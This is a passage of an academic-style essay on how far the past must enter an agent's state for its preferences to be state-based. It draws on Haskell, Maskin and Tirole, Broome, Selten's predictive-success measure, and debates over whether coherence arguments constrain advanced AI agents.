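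The proof starts with any other summary of the past that includes the physical state, can be updated each period and supports recursive evaluation. If two complete histories have the same summary, they have the same utility, so they merge. One period earlier, two histories with the same summary have the same physical state, give every plan the same value, and have matching summaries after any common next step, so they merge too. The same reasoning applies at every earlier date, so each group in the other summary lies inside one of Haskell's groups. The proof for predictive states had the same structure, with forecasts in place of values.

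The theorem assumes a finite horizon and finitely many physical states, and Haskell leaves infinite horizons to later work. The theorem also assumes dynamic consistency, which means that if two plans start with the same consumption, and one will be at least as good as the other tomorrow whatever happens, it must be at least as good today. The procrastinator breaks this axiom unless her state includes the weights on work and play, because tomorrow she will want to put off work again.

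Haskell also fixes a numerical utility scale and compares only summaries that reproduce its numbers. The groups depend only on the consumer's comparisons, but these include comparisons between different pasts. She can't choose a different past once hers has happened, so her later choices can't show whether she values two pasts equally.

### Equal values and equal rankings

Haskell's test separates the walker's two routes to the village, because the same dinner brings her a higher total after the road than after the scenic path. But her preference is memoryless over a state that records only the village.

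Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, use a looser test. They study games in which every player observes all past moves, and they wanted a general definition of the payoff-relevant part of a history, because economists had been choosing it case by case. For a single player, two histories h and h′ belong together if there are numbers a > 0 and b such that, for every future f,

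u(h′, f) = a·u(h, f) + b.

The player then ranks all futures, and all gambles over them, the same way after both histories. The walker's preferences meet this condition with a = 0.1 and b = 1.9. After the road, the totals are 11 for the good inn and 10 for the plain one. Multiplying each by 0.1 and adding 1.9 gives the totals after the path, 3 and 2.9.

With several players, what one of them needs to remember depends on what the others remember. If a rival's prices depend on last spring's weather, a shopkeeper has to keep track of it too, even if it affects nothing else. Maskin and Tirole call a grouping consistent if each player ranks her own strategies the same way throughout a group, provided the others' strategies depend only on the groups. They prove that there is a unique coarsest consistent grouping, using the fact that nobody has to remember more when the other players remember less.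 Their proof covers finitely many actions, and *Payoff-Relevant States in Dynamic Games with Infinite Action Spaces* extends the result to infinitely many.

In some games, players can ignore a past move in one period but need to know it in the next. In one of Maskin and Tirole's examples, three players move in turn, and the first player's move affects the third player's decision but not the second's. Players who can look up the history can still find the first move, but a machine that kept only the current state would have lost it. Maskin and Tirole exclude such cases by assuming that whoever moves next can always affect the present player's decision.

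A single expected-utility maximizer who ranks every gamble over complete futures doesn't have this problem, because a difference that matters tomorrow already affects her ranking today. The woman who guessed heads would prefer a coin loaded towards heads, so her preferences distinguish her two histories before the toss. Haskell needs the extra condition because his consumer's plans can't change the odds.

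### The smallest machine

John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved a similar theorem about computing machines in the 1950s. Their machines read a string of symbols one at a time and output yes or no at the end. Two strings are equivalent if the correct output is the same for both whenever the same symbols, or none, are added to the end of each. A machine with finitely many internal states can do the task if and only if there are finitely many groups of equivalent strings, and the smallest such machine has one state for each group.

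For example, a machine that reads binary numbers and checks whether they are divisible by 3 needs three states, one for each remainder. Appending a digit d to a number n gives 2n + d, so the old remainder and the digit determine the new remainder. The numbers 4 and 7 both leave a remainder of 1, and appending the digit 1 turns them into 9 and 15, which are both divisible by 3.

Adding the same symbol to the end of two equivalent strings keeps them equivalent. If some continuation separated the longer strings, then the added symbol followed by that continuation would separate the original ones. The machine's task is like a preference that approves some complete histories and rejects the rest.

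### Preference memory

These results suggest a way to measure how far a preference is from being state-based. We first choose a definition of the environment state that includes the time, so that histories which share a state have the same length. Two histories that share a state belong to the same group if the agent ranks all gambles over what comes next in the same way after both. The preference is state-based, relative to this definition, if each state has only one group. If some state has more, the excess is *preference memory*, which we can measure in bits as log₂ of the largest number of groups at any state.

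The hall agent has two groups, "front" and "side", so its preference memory is one bit. With ten doors, it would still need only one bit if it always strictly preferred one room to the other, because it would only have to remember which room it wants. Recording the door would take log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

An agent that maximizes a discounted sum of rewards needs no preference memory. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and two histories have earned totals of 5 and 2 in three periods. A future worth v from now on brings the totals to 5 + 0.729v and 2 + 0.729v. The gap is 3 whatever v is, so the agent ranks futures identically after both histories. Haskell also finds that discounted expected utility requires no memory, but that is because his consumer's values count only future rewards. If they included past rewards, his test would treat the two histories as different, and the consumer's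 state would need a running total of rewards.

Suppose an agent visits the building N times and wants to have used the front door a prime number of times by the end. The environment state is the agent's location and the number of visits left. After 50 of 100 visits, the agent may have used the front door anywhere from 0 to 50 times, and any two of these 51 counts require different choices in some gamble over the remaining visits. Its preference memory is log₂ 51, or about 5.7 bits.

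Near the end, some different counts can share a state. With three of ten visits left, an agent that has used the front door three times can finish with a count of 3, 4, 5 or 6, and one that has used it five times can finish with 5, 6, 7 or 8. In both cases the possible totals are prime, not prime, prime and not prime, in that order, so the two agents have the same preferences about the remaining visits.

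Without a limit on visits, no two counts merge. If n and n + d did, then for every m from n upwards, m and m + d would be both prime or both not prime. So for any prime p that is at least n, p + d would be prime, as would p + 2d, and so on up to p + pd. But p + pd = p(1 + d), which is not prime.

So no finite machine can track this preference over an unlimited number of visits. More generally, as *Nondeterminism makes unary 1-limited automata concise* (2025) explains, a finite machine that only counts can recognize a set of numbers only if the set eventually repeats in a cycle, which the primes don't. With a fixed number of visits, finite memory is enough because the agent can store the count, which takes at most 10 bits for 1,000 visits. *Lower bounds for the state complexity of probabilistic languages* (2019) discusses a standard measure for such cases called *automaticity*, the size of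 the smallest machine that gives the right answer for every input up to a given length.

A preference about primes requires much more memory if the order of the visits matters. Suppose the agent writes 1 each time it uses the front door and 0 each time it uses the side door, and wants the resulting binary number to be prime. *The automaticity of the set of primes* (2024) proves that a machine that reads numbers digit by digit needs nearly as many states to recognize the primes as it could need for any set of numbers. Over a long series of visits, this agent would at some point have to remember almost its entire history.

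### Habits and wealth

Economists often summarize the past in one number. In one of Haskell's examples, the consumer's enjoyment depends on how far her consumption c exceeds her habit z. Her habit then moves towards what she has just consumed:

new habit = αz + (1 − α)c,

where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose α is ½ and her habit starts at 10. If she consumes 10 and then 20, her habit goes to 10 and then 15. If she consumes 30 and then 10, it goes to 20 and then 15. The two histories merge, because her habit affects her preferences in the same way from then on.

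A single number can still hold a lot of information. Suppose she consumes either 0 or 1 each period, with α still ½. After three periods, her habit is an eighth of its starting value, plus an eighth of her first consumption, a quarter of her second and half of her third. The eight possible histories give eight different habits. After 20 periods there are more than a million possible habits, so if every difference in habit affects how she ranks futures, her preference memory is 20 bits and her habit records her entire consumption history instead of summarizing it. Yet her consumption in the first period changes her habit by only about a millionth.

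Another of Haskell's consumers seeks risk when her wealth is below a target and avoids it when her wealth is above the target. Consider an even chance of a future worth 0 or 10. Haskell's formula gives this gamble a value of about 3.8 when she is above the target (risk parameter 0.1) and about 6.2 when she is below it (risk parameter −0.1), so she prefers a certain 5 in the first case and the gamble in the second. If the state records only whether the market is booming, she also has to remember her wealth, much like the agent that kept a running total of its rewards.

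### What has to come first

Her bank could also keep track of her money, and if the physical state included her bank balance, her preference memory would be zero. Haskell remarks that economic models often treat wealth as a physical constraint and that he is choosing to treat it as part of her tastes. In his model the physical states follow a Markov process that she can't influence, so anything her own choices change has to go into the preference memory. Another example puts her stock of durable goods there, which would include a refrigerator. The hall agent's location depends on its own moves, so even the hall fits the model only if we relax the assumption that the agent can't influence the physical state.

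Haskell takes the physical state as given and reduces only what the preference adds to it. The state he derives is therefore the smallest one that keeps all the physical detail, including detail that the preference ignores. The hall agent doesn't need its one added bit if the physical state already records the door.

Once we fix the physical state, the amount of memory a preference needs is a fact about that preference. Two theorists who both use the state "in the hall" must agree on whether the hall agent needs one bit, and a third who uses a different state can translate their answer. But the measure doesn't determine which physical state to use.

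A small preference memory doesn't mean that the preference is ordinary, either. In the ten-door building, one bit is enough for all 1,024 policies. One bit is also enough for Shah's construction when the policy depends only on the present state, because the agent just has to remember whether it has already departed from the policy. A creature that twitches according to such a rule therefore needs as little memory as the hall agent.

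Even a tiny difference in preferences can require extra state. Suppose three rooms are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to an agent that came in by the front door, and 1, 0.501 and 0 if it came in by the side door. The agent ranks the rooms the same way in both cases, but a gamble that gives the best room with probability 0.5005 and the worst otherwise is better than the middle room after the front door and worse after the side door. The agent therefore needs one bit to record which door it used. Maskin and Tirole note that in almost every game in which each player always has at least three actions, no two histories can be grouped into one state, because slight changes to the payoffs separate them. They suggest that minor causes should have minor effects, and prove that in almost all games with a given grouping of histories, small changes to the payoffs leave an equilibrium close to each original one.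 This supports ignoring tiny differences in practice, although someone still has to decide which differences are tiny.

### Beliefs and tastes

An agent can need preference memory even if it cares only about the future. Suppose an agent wants only to find a prize, and believes that the prize is probably in room A if the agent entered by the front door and in room B if it entered by the side door. The door has nothing to do with where the prize is. Because of its belief, though, the agent chooses like the hall agent and needs the same bit.

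In Haskell's model, a consumer's memory can affect how likely she thinks an outcome is, how much she values it, or both, and her behaviour may not show which. For example, a room with a 0.9 chance of containing a prize worth 3 is worth 2.7, and so is a room with a 0.3 chance of containing a prize worth 9. Haskell describes this as an entanglement of beliefs and tastes, and gives conditions under which the memory divides into a part for each. Two of the conditions are that each physical state allows the same range of memories, and that every difference in memory affects either the evaluation of risk or the evaluation of consumption over time.

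An experimenter might tell the superstitious agent from the hall agent by letting both see where the prize is. The superstitious agent would go to the prize, while the hall agent would still choose its room by the door. This is harder with another of Haskell's consumers, whose anxiety is her subjective probability of a disaster. Her anxiety rises after a disaster, fades in normal times, and makes her unhappy in itself. If she is cautious after a disaster, it may be because she expects another one or because she wants to avoid feeling anxious. Reassuring her wouldn't settle the question, because it could change both her forecast and how she feels.

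## Which differences between outcomes should count

Defining the predictive state requires a tolerance for faint traces, and defining the smallest state for a given preference requires a tolerance for tiny differences in value. In both cases, someone has to decide which differences matter. Philosophers of decision theory faced the same question when they tried to defend axioms such as transitivity against counterexamples.

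Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells a counterexample by the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest picks one of two desserts and leaves the other for his host. He takes a big apple rather than an orange, and an orange rather than a small apple. But when the choice is between the two apples, he politely takes the small one. His preferences run in a circle, like the apple-and-quince trader's, yet he seems perfectly sensible. The usual defence is that taking the small apple out of politeness is a different outcome from taking it when the alternative is an orange. There are then four outcomes, and he ranks them consistently:

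small apple, out of politeness ≻ big apple ≻ orange ≻ small apple.

This is state augmentation applied to menus, because the outcome now records which other options were available. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (2024) shows that this method can make any cyclic preferences transitive. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Write A′ for "A when the alternative was B" and A″ for "A when the alternative was C". Then A′ ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A″, which is transitive. In Filipović's example, an investor named Herb wants only a high return but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates certain pairings. Splitting "Fiat" into two outcomes makes his preferences as consistent as the polite guest's.

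John Broome, a philosopher and economist, pointed out in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that if every such redescription is acceptable, transitivity forbids nothing.

### Machina's mother

The independence axiom has a similar problem. In 1989 the economist Mark Machina described a mother who has two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and one treat that she can't divide. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a fair coin than give it to either. Peter Diamond had made a related point in 1967 about society, which may prefer a lottery between two equally deserving people to picking one of them.

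The mother's preference violates Independence. "Abigail gets it" and "Benjamin gets it" are equally good, so they must stay equally good when we mix each half and half with "Abigail gets it". The first mixture gives the treat to Abigail for certain and the second is the coin toss, so the toss can't be better than giving the treat to Abigail.

Expected utility can fit her choice if the outcomes include how the child got the treat. For example, if a child receiving it outright is worth 1 and a child receiving it after a fair toss is worth 1.5, the toss is worth ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.5, which is more than giving the treat outright.

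The new description also explains what she does next. Suppose Abigail wins the toss and Benjamin objects that their mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, so she ought to toss again. If the mother's state is just "holding the treat", he is right, and the same reasoning would have her toss again after every result. Machina's mother would tell him that he has had his chance. If her state records that Abigail won a fair toss, handing over the treat is worth 1.5, while a second toss, which makes Abigail win twice, might be worth only 1. As with the agent in the hall, whether an act is right for her depends on what happened before it.

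If the fairness of the toss is part of the outcome, the outcome has to include the odds as well as the result, because a coin weighted nine to one towards Abigail could have given her the same win less fairly. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires the mother to compare every gamble over the outcomes, including one that gives "Abigail gets it after a fair toss" with certainty. Nobody could offer her that gamble, because a fair toss gives Benjamin an even chance of winning.

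Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can redescriptions of outcomes salvage the axioms of decision theory?*, judge such rescues by whether they hold up when worked out fully with decision theory's own tools. They find that redescription succeeds imperfectly in Sen's case and comes close in Ellsberg's, where people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown ones. It fails in Maurice Allais's case. Many people prefer a guaranteed million to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing, yet they also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The first choice implies that 0.11 times the utility of a million exceeds 0.10 times that of five million plus 0.01 times that of nothing, and the second implies the reverse. The tempting redescription is that "nothing, after turning down a guaranteed million" is worse than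 plain "nothing".

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would still keep the expected-utility rule and constrain the utility function. He accepts that Mongin and Baccelli may be right to call this impractical for regret, and that it may be more convenient to define utility over material goods and revise the rule. Either way, a theory of behaviour gets its content from something other than the bare rule.

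### Broome's answer

Broome's remedy is a *principle of individuation*, under which two outcomes count as different if and only if they differ in a way that could give someone a rational ground for preferring one of them. He also gives a version that lets people describe outcomes as finely as they like but adds *rational requirements of indifference*, under which a rational person must be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in a way that justifies a preference.

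Herb fails under both versions. If his hatred of certain pairings is no reason to distinguish one purchase of Fiat from another, then under the principle there are only three outcomes, and his preferences among them are circular. Under the requirement there are four outcomes, but he must be indifferent between the two versions of Fiat, and he ranks one first and the other last. The mother passes, because fairness between children is a good reason to care how the treat was awarded.

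Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because refusing the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. Broome thinks a difference between outcomes counts if it affects how good they are. If refusing really is cowardly, then staying at home after refusing the mountains is a worse outcome than staying at home after turning down Rome, and Maurice may treat them as different.

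Followers of David Hume can't accept this. Hume held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger. A moderate Humean adds only that a person's preferences must be consistent with one another. But a requirement to be indifferent between two outcomes rules out preferring either one, whatever else the person wants. Broome argued from this that the Humean must either accept that reason can judge what people want or admit that consistency never constrains their choices.

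Filipović objects that it is hard to say which facts justify a distinction. Suppose Maurice prefers the mountains to staying at home only because, having refused them, he would end up watching a documentary about mountains and feel silly. To decide whether that feeling counts, we need to know whether it makes the outcome worse, and to decide that, we need to know whether he may reasonably care about it. If feeling silly counts, it isn't clear why Herb's hatred doesn't. Broome would need a list of permitted feelings, and Maurice could still ask why he should give up an option he values more.

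Under Broome's principle, the door in the two-door hall does not count as a difference between outcomes unless the agent has a good reason to care about it. Without such a reason, "room A after the front door" and "room A after the side door" must be equally good, and likewise for room B. The agent's preferences then form a circle, because it prefers room A after the front door and room B after the side door. But if staff use the side door and have their lockers in room B, the door may count. The principle therefore selects one representation only if there is one correct answer about which reasons are good.

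Even with that answer, we couldn't use the principle to predict what machines will do. Buchak's *Decision Theory* traces philosophers' interest in the subject to two questions, how people ought to act and what their actions reveal about their minds. Broome's principle concerns the first, and José Luis Bermúdez doubts that it helps answer even that question. According to the review of *Decision Theory and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that a theory about which outcomes are really better can assess new choices but can't guide action. To forecast with the principle, we would also have to assume that capable agents want only what it is rational to want. Most people who worry about advanced AI reject that assumption, because they expect that a very intelligent machine could want almost anything.

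Filipović would stop redescribing outcomes more finely and accept that axioms such as transitivity hold only in some domains. In Sen's dining room example, transitivity over types of fruit would then not apply. He adds that money pumps can't show which description is right unless we already assume that outcomes are exchangeable goods.

### Leaving the choice to the agent

Mamou defends the Humean by separating decision theory from a theory of representation, which would have to determine which descriptions of outcomes are legitimate. Decision theory starts after somebody has written down everything the agent cares about, so Mamou thinks Broome made a category mistake in expecting it to settle that question. For example, a textbook writer who offers someone bets on the colour of a ball assumes that she cares about the money and not about the beauty of the ball. Psychologists similarly assume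 that two wordings describe the same outcome when they call people inconsistent for preferring a policy that saves 200 of 600 patients to a gamble, but preferring the gamble when the policy "lets 400 die".

Filipović replies that Herb is not at fault under this proposal, because he cares about how the shares are paired. Similarly, a description of everything the hall agent cares about includes the door. Mamou's proposal thus leads back to defining the state by each agent's preferences, so the state can differ between agents and every expected-utility preference is state-based.

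Richard Jeffrey's decision theory doesn't require choosing one description, because it gives outcomes a value at every stage and under every description, but the value of a coarse outcome can change with what the agent knows about its past. That value is the average of the values of the outcome's finer versions, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the hall agent gets 3 from the right room and 0 from the wrong one. If it doesn't yet know which door it will use, and thinks the two equally likely whichever room it chooses, each room is worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5. After it has come in by the front, room A is worth 3 and room B is worth 0. Mamou similarly finds that Jeffrey's theory doesn't settle whether Maurice is rational, because Maurice can say that "staying at home" never captured the choice he faced.

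James Dreier, another defender of the Humean, proposed a test based on the agent's other preferences. If Maurice ranks staying at home without cowardice above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, transitivity requires him to rank staying at home without cowardice above mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because staying at home when mountaineering is on offer makes him a coward. Dreier calls such a preference *non-practical* and thinks Maurice can find out whether he has it by imagining the case. If he lacks it, or if he never noticed that his choices formed a cycle, he is irrational.

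Mamou's counterexample is Mauricette, who also chooses in a circle, but does so because she gets homesick in Rome when she could have stayed at home. She seems reasonable, yet she need not prefer staying at home to mountaineering in any imagined case. This objection compares the wrong pair of outcomes. Her feelings make Rome with homesickness and Rome without it different outcomes, so she needs to prefer Rome without homesickness to staying at home, and she may well do so. Mamou's objection to the number of comparisons is stronger, since an agent with many options would have to examine a long list of impossible choices before it could trust its own description of the outcomes.

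Filipović worries that Herb may also pass the test, because he could have all the non-practical preferences it requires. The test is therefore a weak standard of rationality, but it can still distinguish between agents. One hall agent might prefer room A after the front door to room A after the side door, while another goes to A from the front out of habit and is indifferent between the two. Both enter the same rooms, but only the first passes. Grace's reply to Shah presupposed facts of this kind, about which distinctions a creature's own preferences make. Experimenters may struggle to discover such facts about a machine, because they can't offer it the impossible choices and would have to rely on its reports or its internal workings.

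Pettit (1991), in *Decision Theory and Folk Psychology*, based the distinctions on what moves people. As Mamou explains the view, people want the properties that outcomes have, and the same outcome can attract and repel them through different properties. An evening at the cinema may promise a good film and also disappoint one's mother. Outcomes are the same if they share the properties that matter to the person, and we learn which ones matter from how we ordinarily explain what people do. Filipović sets the view aside because, on Pettit's own account, it keeps decision theory from being a practical guide. That isn't a problem for someone who wants to predict an agent. The door counts if and only if it moves the agent, so Pettit's approach describes each agent without implying that any should be different.

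### What people find important

Ngo thinks the claim that capable agents are coherent rules something out only if we classify outcomes by the features people find important and ignore features that are spread over time. A defender of the claim would also have to assume that the agent starts with reasonable beliefs and isn't indifferent between too many outcomes.

Requiring differences to be important doesn't exclude the choice of door, since an immigration officer cares a great deal about which way a traveller came into the country. The rule against features spread over time does exclude it, but that rule depends on the distinction between states and histories that the classification was supposed to establish. The rule also excludes things people find important, such as whether a runner won her medal fairly. Ngo thinks that people who judge acts by moral rules or by character care about trajectories,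 and that almost everyone judges in these ways sometimes.

The assumptions about beliefs and indifference matter as well. Without the one about beliefs, the superstitious agent that expects the prize in room A on front-door days is coherent, and so is anyone else whose odd behaviour fits some odd starting belief. A commenter noted that ties between the best trajectories have probability zero if we draw rewards at random from a continuous distribution. But a person who doesn't care exactly when a leaf rustles is indifferent between enormous numbers of trajectories, and coarser outcomes produce more ties.

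Another commenter argued that the right set of outcomes must be smaller than the set of all trajectories, because the full set would allow machines that are visibly stupid. He guessed that the theorem would still be worrying with the smaller set. Ngo answered that an agent following a moral rule might do best by violating the axioms, so the violation would not be stupid. "Visibly stupid" is a human judgment about waste, and using it to predict what machines will do requires evidence that they will count the same things as waste.

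### What an optimization process would notice

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, suggested a classification that relies less on human taste. He put two trajectories in the same group if no optimization process in the part of the universe we can affect is likely to distinguish between them. An optimization process is anything that selects for better performance, such as evolution or AI training. His example is an agent that twitches in a random sequence. If it twitches or stays still at each of 100 moments, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible sequences, and presumably no optimization process distinguishes between them. They all fall into one group, so no utility function over the groups can reward one sequence alone, and Shah's construction fails.

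The exclusion is weaker than it looks. If all the sequences are equally good, the agent loses nothing by choosing any of them. Dai's classification makes the twitching a mistake only if it uses up something that an optimizer would notice, such as food or time. Someone might also care about the sequence. For example, a company that marks its machines' output with a secret random pattern, so that it can recognize its own work later, distinguishes that sequence from the rest.

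Whether the hall's two doors fall into one group depends on which other optimizers exist. If nobody has a use for the difference, the doors are in one group and the agent's behaviour is inconsistent. If one developer trains robots to send deliveries from the side door to room B, the difference counts for every agent, even those that this developer will never meet, because the groups must respect the distinctions that any optimizer makes. The hall agent may itself be an optimizer, in which case its own interest in the door is enough, and the claim that capable agents are coherent over these groups becomes trivial. Dai could count only the processes that produced the agent. Each agent would then have a definite classification, apart from the vagueness of "likely to distinguish", and that classification would depend on how the agent was trained.

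With that restriction, Dai's claim is a forecast that can turn out false, since it says that training or evolution will remove the losses they can detect. Ngo replied with Shah's point that such forecasts rest on facts about the people or processes that build agents, not on coherence theorems. Dai still thought it worth noting that Yudkowsky's claim isn't empty on one reasonable reading. He also reminded Shah that Yudkowsky had distinguished cognitively powerful agents from highly optimized ones. Yudkowsky gave a 75% probability that any agent powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival would have undergone strong, general optimization. That is an estimate about engineering, which he couldn't have proved from the axioms.

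### Natural properties

The philosopher David Lewis hoped to rank descriptions without consulting anyone's interests. In a 1983 paper he argued that some properties mark real similarities between things, while others group things arbitrarily. Negative charge is *perfectly natural*, while "green and first seen before 2050, or blue and not first seen before 2050" is very unnatural, although it applies to plenty of objects. Other properties are more natural the more directly we can define them from the perfectly natural ones.

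Lewis applied the ranking to a problem much like Shah's. A person's behaviour fits many bizarre combinations of beliefs and desires as well as it fits the ordinary one. He proposed that, other things being equal, the correct interpretation gives her beliefs and desires the more natural contents. This counts against a utility function made to fit a thousand arbitrary twitches, because nobody can define the set of trajectories it rewards without listing the twitches.

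But a ranking doesn't give a cutoff. The perfectly natural properties together give the complete physical state, and all trajectory utilities may be state-based relative to that state. Rooms, doors and fruit are all far less natural than charge and mass, and if their rank depends on the length of a definition, it depends on how we measure complexity. The ranking also doesn't put present facts above past ones. "Came in by the front door" describes where the agent was and "is in room A" describes where it is, but a location a minute ago is about as natural as a location now, so the ranking gives no reason to ignore which door the agent used.

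Lewis's rule also applies to interpretations, not desires. A collector who really wants emeralds that are green if first seen before 2050 and blue otherwise has made no mistake, though we would need good evidence before believing that she wants this. In the hall, such evidence is easy to get. After one visit, "it likes room A" is the more natural reading of the agent's behaviour. Once we have seen it choose room B after coming in by the side door, that reading no longer fits, and the natural one that remains is that its preference depends on the door it came in by.

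## Whether limits on memory or complexity restore content

Lewis's ranking of properties has no cutoff, but a limit on the size of the state would provide one. Someone who claims that capable agents have preferences over states could let the state record something about the past, as long as the record is small. She could then deny that the whole history counts as a state, and so reject the argument that some state-based preference fits any behaviour.

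### One bit for a thousand policies

Suppose she lets the state in the ten-door building include one extra bit. If she decides in advance that the bit records the door's colour, only four policies fit. If she may choose what the bit records after watching the agent, all 1,024 policies fit, because she can set the bit to 1 for the doors from which the agent goes to room A and to 0 for the others. This works for any number of doors.

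She would need ten yes-or-no answers to tell a colleague which doors set the bit to 1, as many as she would need to list the agent's choices. The augmentation counts as small only because the limit doesn't cover the rule that sets the bit.

### Ten visits

A limit on memory excludes much more when the agent has to use the same rule repeatedly. Suppose the hall agent makes ten visits, and on each one a coin toss decides whether it uses the front or the side door. By its first choice of room it has seen one door, so there are two possible histories. By its second there are four, and by its tenth there are 1,024. The total is

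2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2¹¹ − 2 = 2,046.

A deterministic policy and the list of doors together fix the agent's earlier choices, so we can leave those choices out of the histories. A policy picks one of two rooms for each history, so there are 2²⁰⁴⁶ policies, a number with 616 digits.

Now suppose the agent has only one bit of memory and must follow the same rules on every visit, which makes it an automaton with two internal states. For each of the four combinations of bit and door, its rules specify a room and a new value for the bit. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign the rooms and another 16 ways to assign the new values. The bit can start at 0 or 1, so there are at most 16 × 16 × 2 = 512 automata.

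Many of these behave alike. The labels make no difference, so we can call the starting state 0. The automaton uses its memory only if at least one door takes it from 0 to 1, which is true of three of the four possible pairs of moves from 0. All four pairs of moves from 1 are possible. The two states must also pair doors with rooms differently, which leaves 4 × 3 = 12 possibilities. So 3 × 4 × 12 = 144 policies require the bit and four don't, for a total of 148.

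These are also the policies that a utility with one extra bit can make uniquely best. The agent's choice of room doesn't affect the coin or the bit, so if the reward on each visit depends only on the bit, the door and the room, the best choice depends only on the bit and the door. Conversely, for any of the 148 policies, a reward of 1 for the automaton's choice and 0 for the other room makes that policy the only best one.

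With S internal states, the same reasoning gives at most S × S²ˢ × 2²ˢ automata.

| Internal states | Memory | Policies allowed, out of 2²⁰⁴⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 4 |
| 2 | 1 bit | at most 2⁹ (in fact 148) |
| 4 | 2 bits | at most 2²⁶ |
| 64 | 6 bits | at most 2⁹⁰² |
| 1,023 | just under 10 bits | all |

An automaton with 1,023 states can remember every door it used on earlier visits, so it can follow any policy. A memory limit therefore has to be well below the length of the history to exclude any policy.

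The figures also depend on the rules staying the same from visit to visit. If the rules can change, one bit of memory allows up to 2 × 256¹⁰ = 2⁸¹ policies. That is still a tiny share, but the agent then needs a clock, which also takes memory.

The effect of a memory limit also depends on what counts as an observation. Suppose the agent makes only one choice, at the end, and receives the list of ten doors as a single message with 1,024 possible values. Then one bit of memory is enough for every rule for choosing the room, as it was in the building with ten doors.

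### Selten's measure

The economist Reinhard Selten supplied a way to compare such claims. Selten (1989), in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, considers theories that predict only that the outcome will belong to some set. He scores them by

m = r − a,

where r is the hit rate, the share of observed cases that fall in the set, and a is the area, the share of all possible outcomes that the set contains.

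If the state may record the whole history, every policy fits, so the hit rate r and the area a are both 1 and the score m is 0. The claim that some one-bit record fits the agent in the ten-door building also scores 0, because the area includes every policy that any choice of bit would allow. But the claim that the agent has one bit over ten visits has an area of almost zero, so its score nearly equals its hit rate.

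A moderate amount of augmentation can score best. Suppose that of 100 agents in the ten-door building, 30 always go to the same room, 60 make choices that depend at most on the door's colour, and 80 make choices that depend at most on its corridor. Utility over rooms scores 0.30 − 0.002 = 0.298, recording the door's colour scores 0.60 − 0.004 = 0.596, and recording its corridor scores 0.80 − 0.031 = 0.769. Recording the door itself scores 0.

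Selten compared r − a with two alternatives, r/a and (r − a)/(1 − a), and gave axioms that single out the difference, up to scale. If a theory allows one more of N possible outcomes, and that outcome has probability p, the hit rate r rises by p and the area a by 1/N, so the difference improves whenever p exceeds 1/N. The ratio r/a is highest for a theory that predicts only the most common outcome, even if that outcome is rare.

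Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, applied the measure to data on household spending. When households pass a consistency test, it can be hard to know whether the theory has succeeded or the test is so weak that "almost anything goes".

Demuynck (2015), in *Statistical inference for measures of predictive success*, then tested models that differ in how much of the past can affect a consumer's utility. His data covered 671 Spanish households that bought tobacco in each of eight quarters. To estimate each model's area, he drew 1,000 sets of random purchases that each household could have afforded and counted how many fitted the model. The percentages below follow from the three Selten scores he reports.

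| What utility in a quarter depends on | Households that fit | Random data that fit | r − a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current purchases, with no planning across quarters | 92% | 91% | 0.012 |
| Current purchases, with spending planned across quarters | 0.15% (one household) | 0.02% | 0.001 |
| The same, plus last quarter's tobacco | 26% | 23% | 0.033 |
| The same, plus a running stock of past tobacco | 53% | 38% | 0.151 |

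Only the model with a running stock is clearly better than chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.113 to 0.188. The stock is a single number, much like the habit of Haskell's consumer, so a small augmentation has content and the evidence supports it. The second model has the highest r/a ratio, 6.7, but that figure is based on one household and has a confidence interval from −6.5 to 19.8.

These scores depend on which outcomes count as possible and how we weigh them, as Demuynck notes. If an observer of the ten-door building records only the colours of the doors, there are four possible policies, and utility over room and colour allows all of them, so its area is 1 instead of 0.004. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) fixes the set of possible relationships and a reference rule before considering any theory. This makes the comparison fair because the background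 is the same for every theory, but someone still has to choose that background.

*How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) proposes testing how well a theory fits simulated data when nobody can list what the theory allows. It finds that a popular three-parameter version of prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, fits simulated data fairly well, which makes its success with real data less impressive.

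An area can also be small for an arbitrary reason. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) compares two models that each allow half of the possible patterns, though only one captures a clear regularity. Selten's measure counts them as equally restrictive. Suppose a random list assigns a room to each door in the ten-door building, and the final state records only whether the agent's room agrees with the list. A strict utility over "agrees" and "disagrees" fits two policies, the same number as a strict utility over rooms.

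### Description length

To tell the random list from the rooms, we have to count the length of the theory's own statement. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, goes part of the way by treating a theory as a code. A good theory shortens the message needed to report the data, and a flexible one has to pay a penalty, which is the logarithm of

the sum, over all possible data sets, of the highest probability that any version of the theory gives to that data set.

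If a theory allows only certain deterministic policies, the highest probability is 1 for each allowed policy and 0 for every other, so the sum is the number of allowed policies. The penalty is 1 bit for a utility over rooms, 2 for colour, 5 for corridor and 10 for the door itself. Listing the agent's ten choices also takes 10 bits, so a utility over room and door does not compress them.

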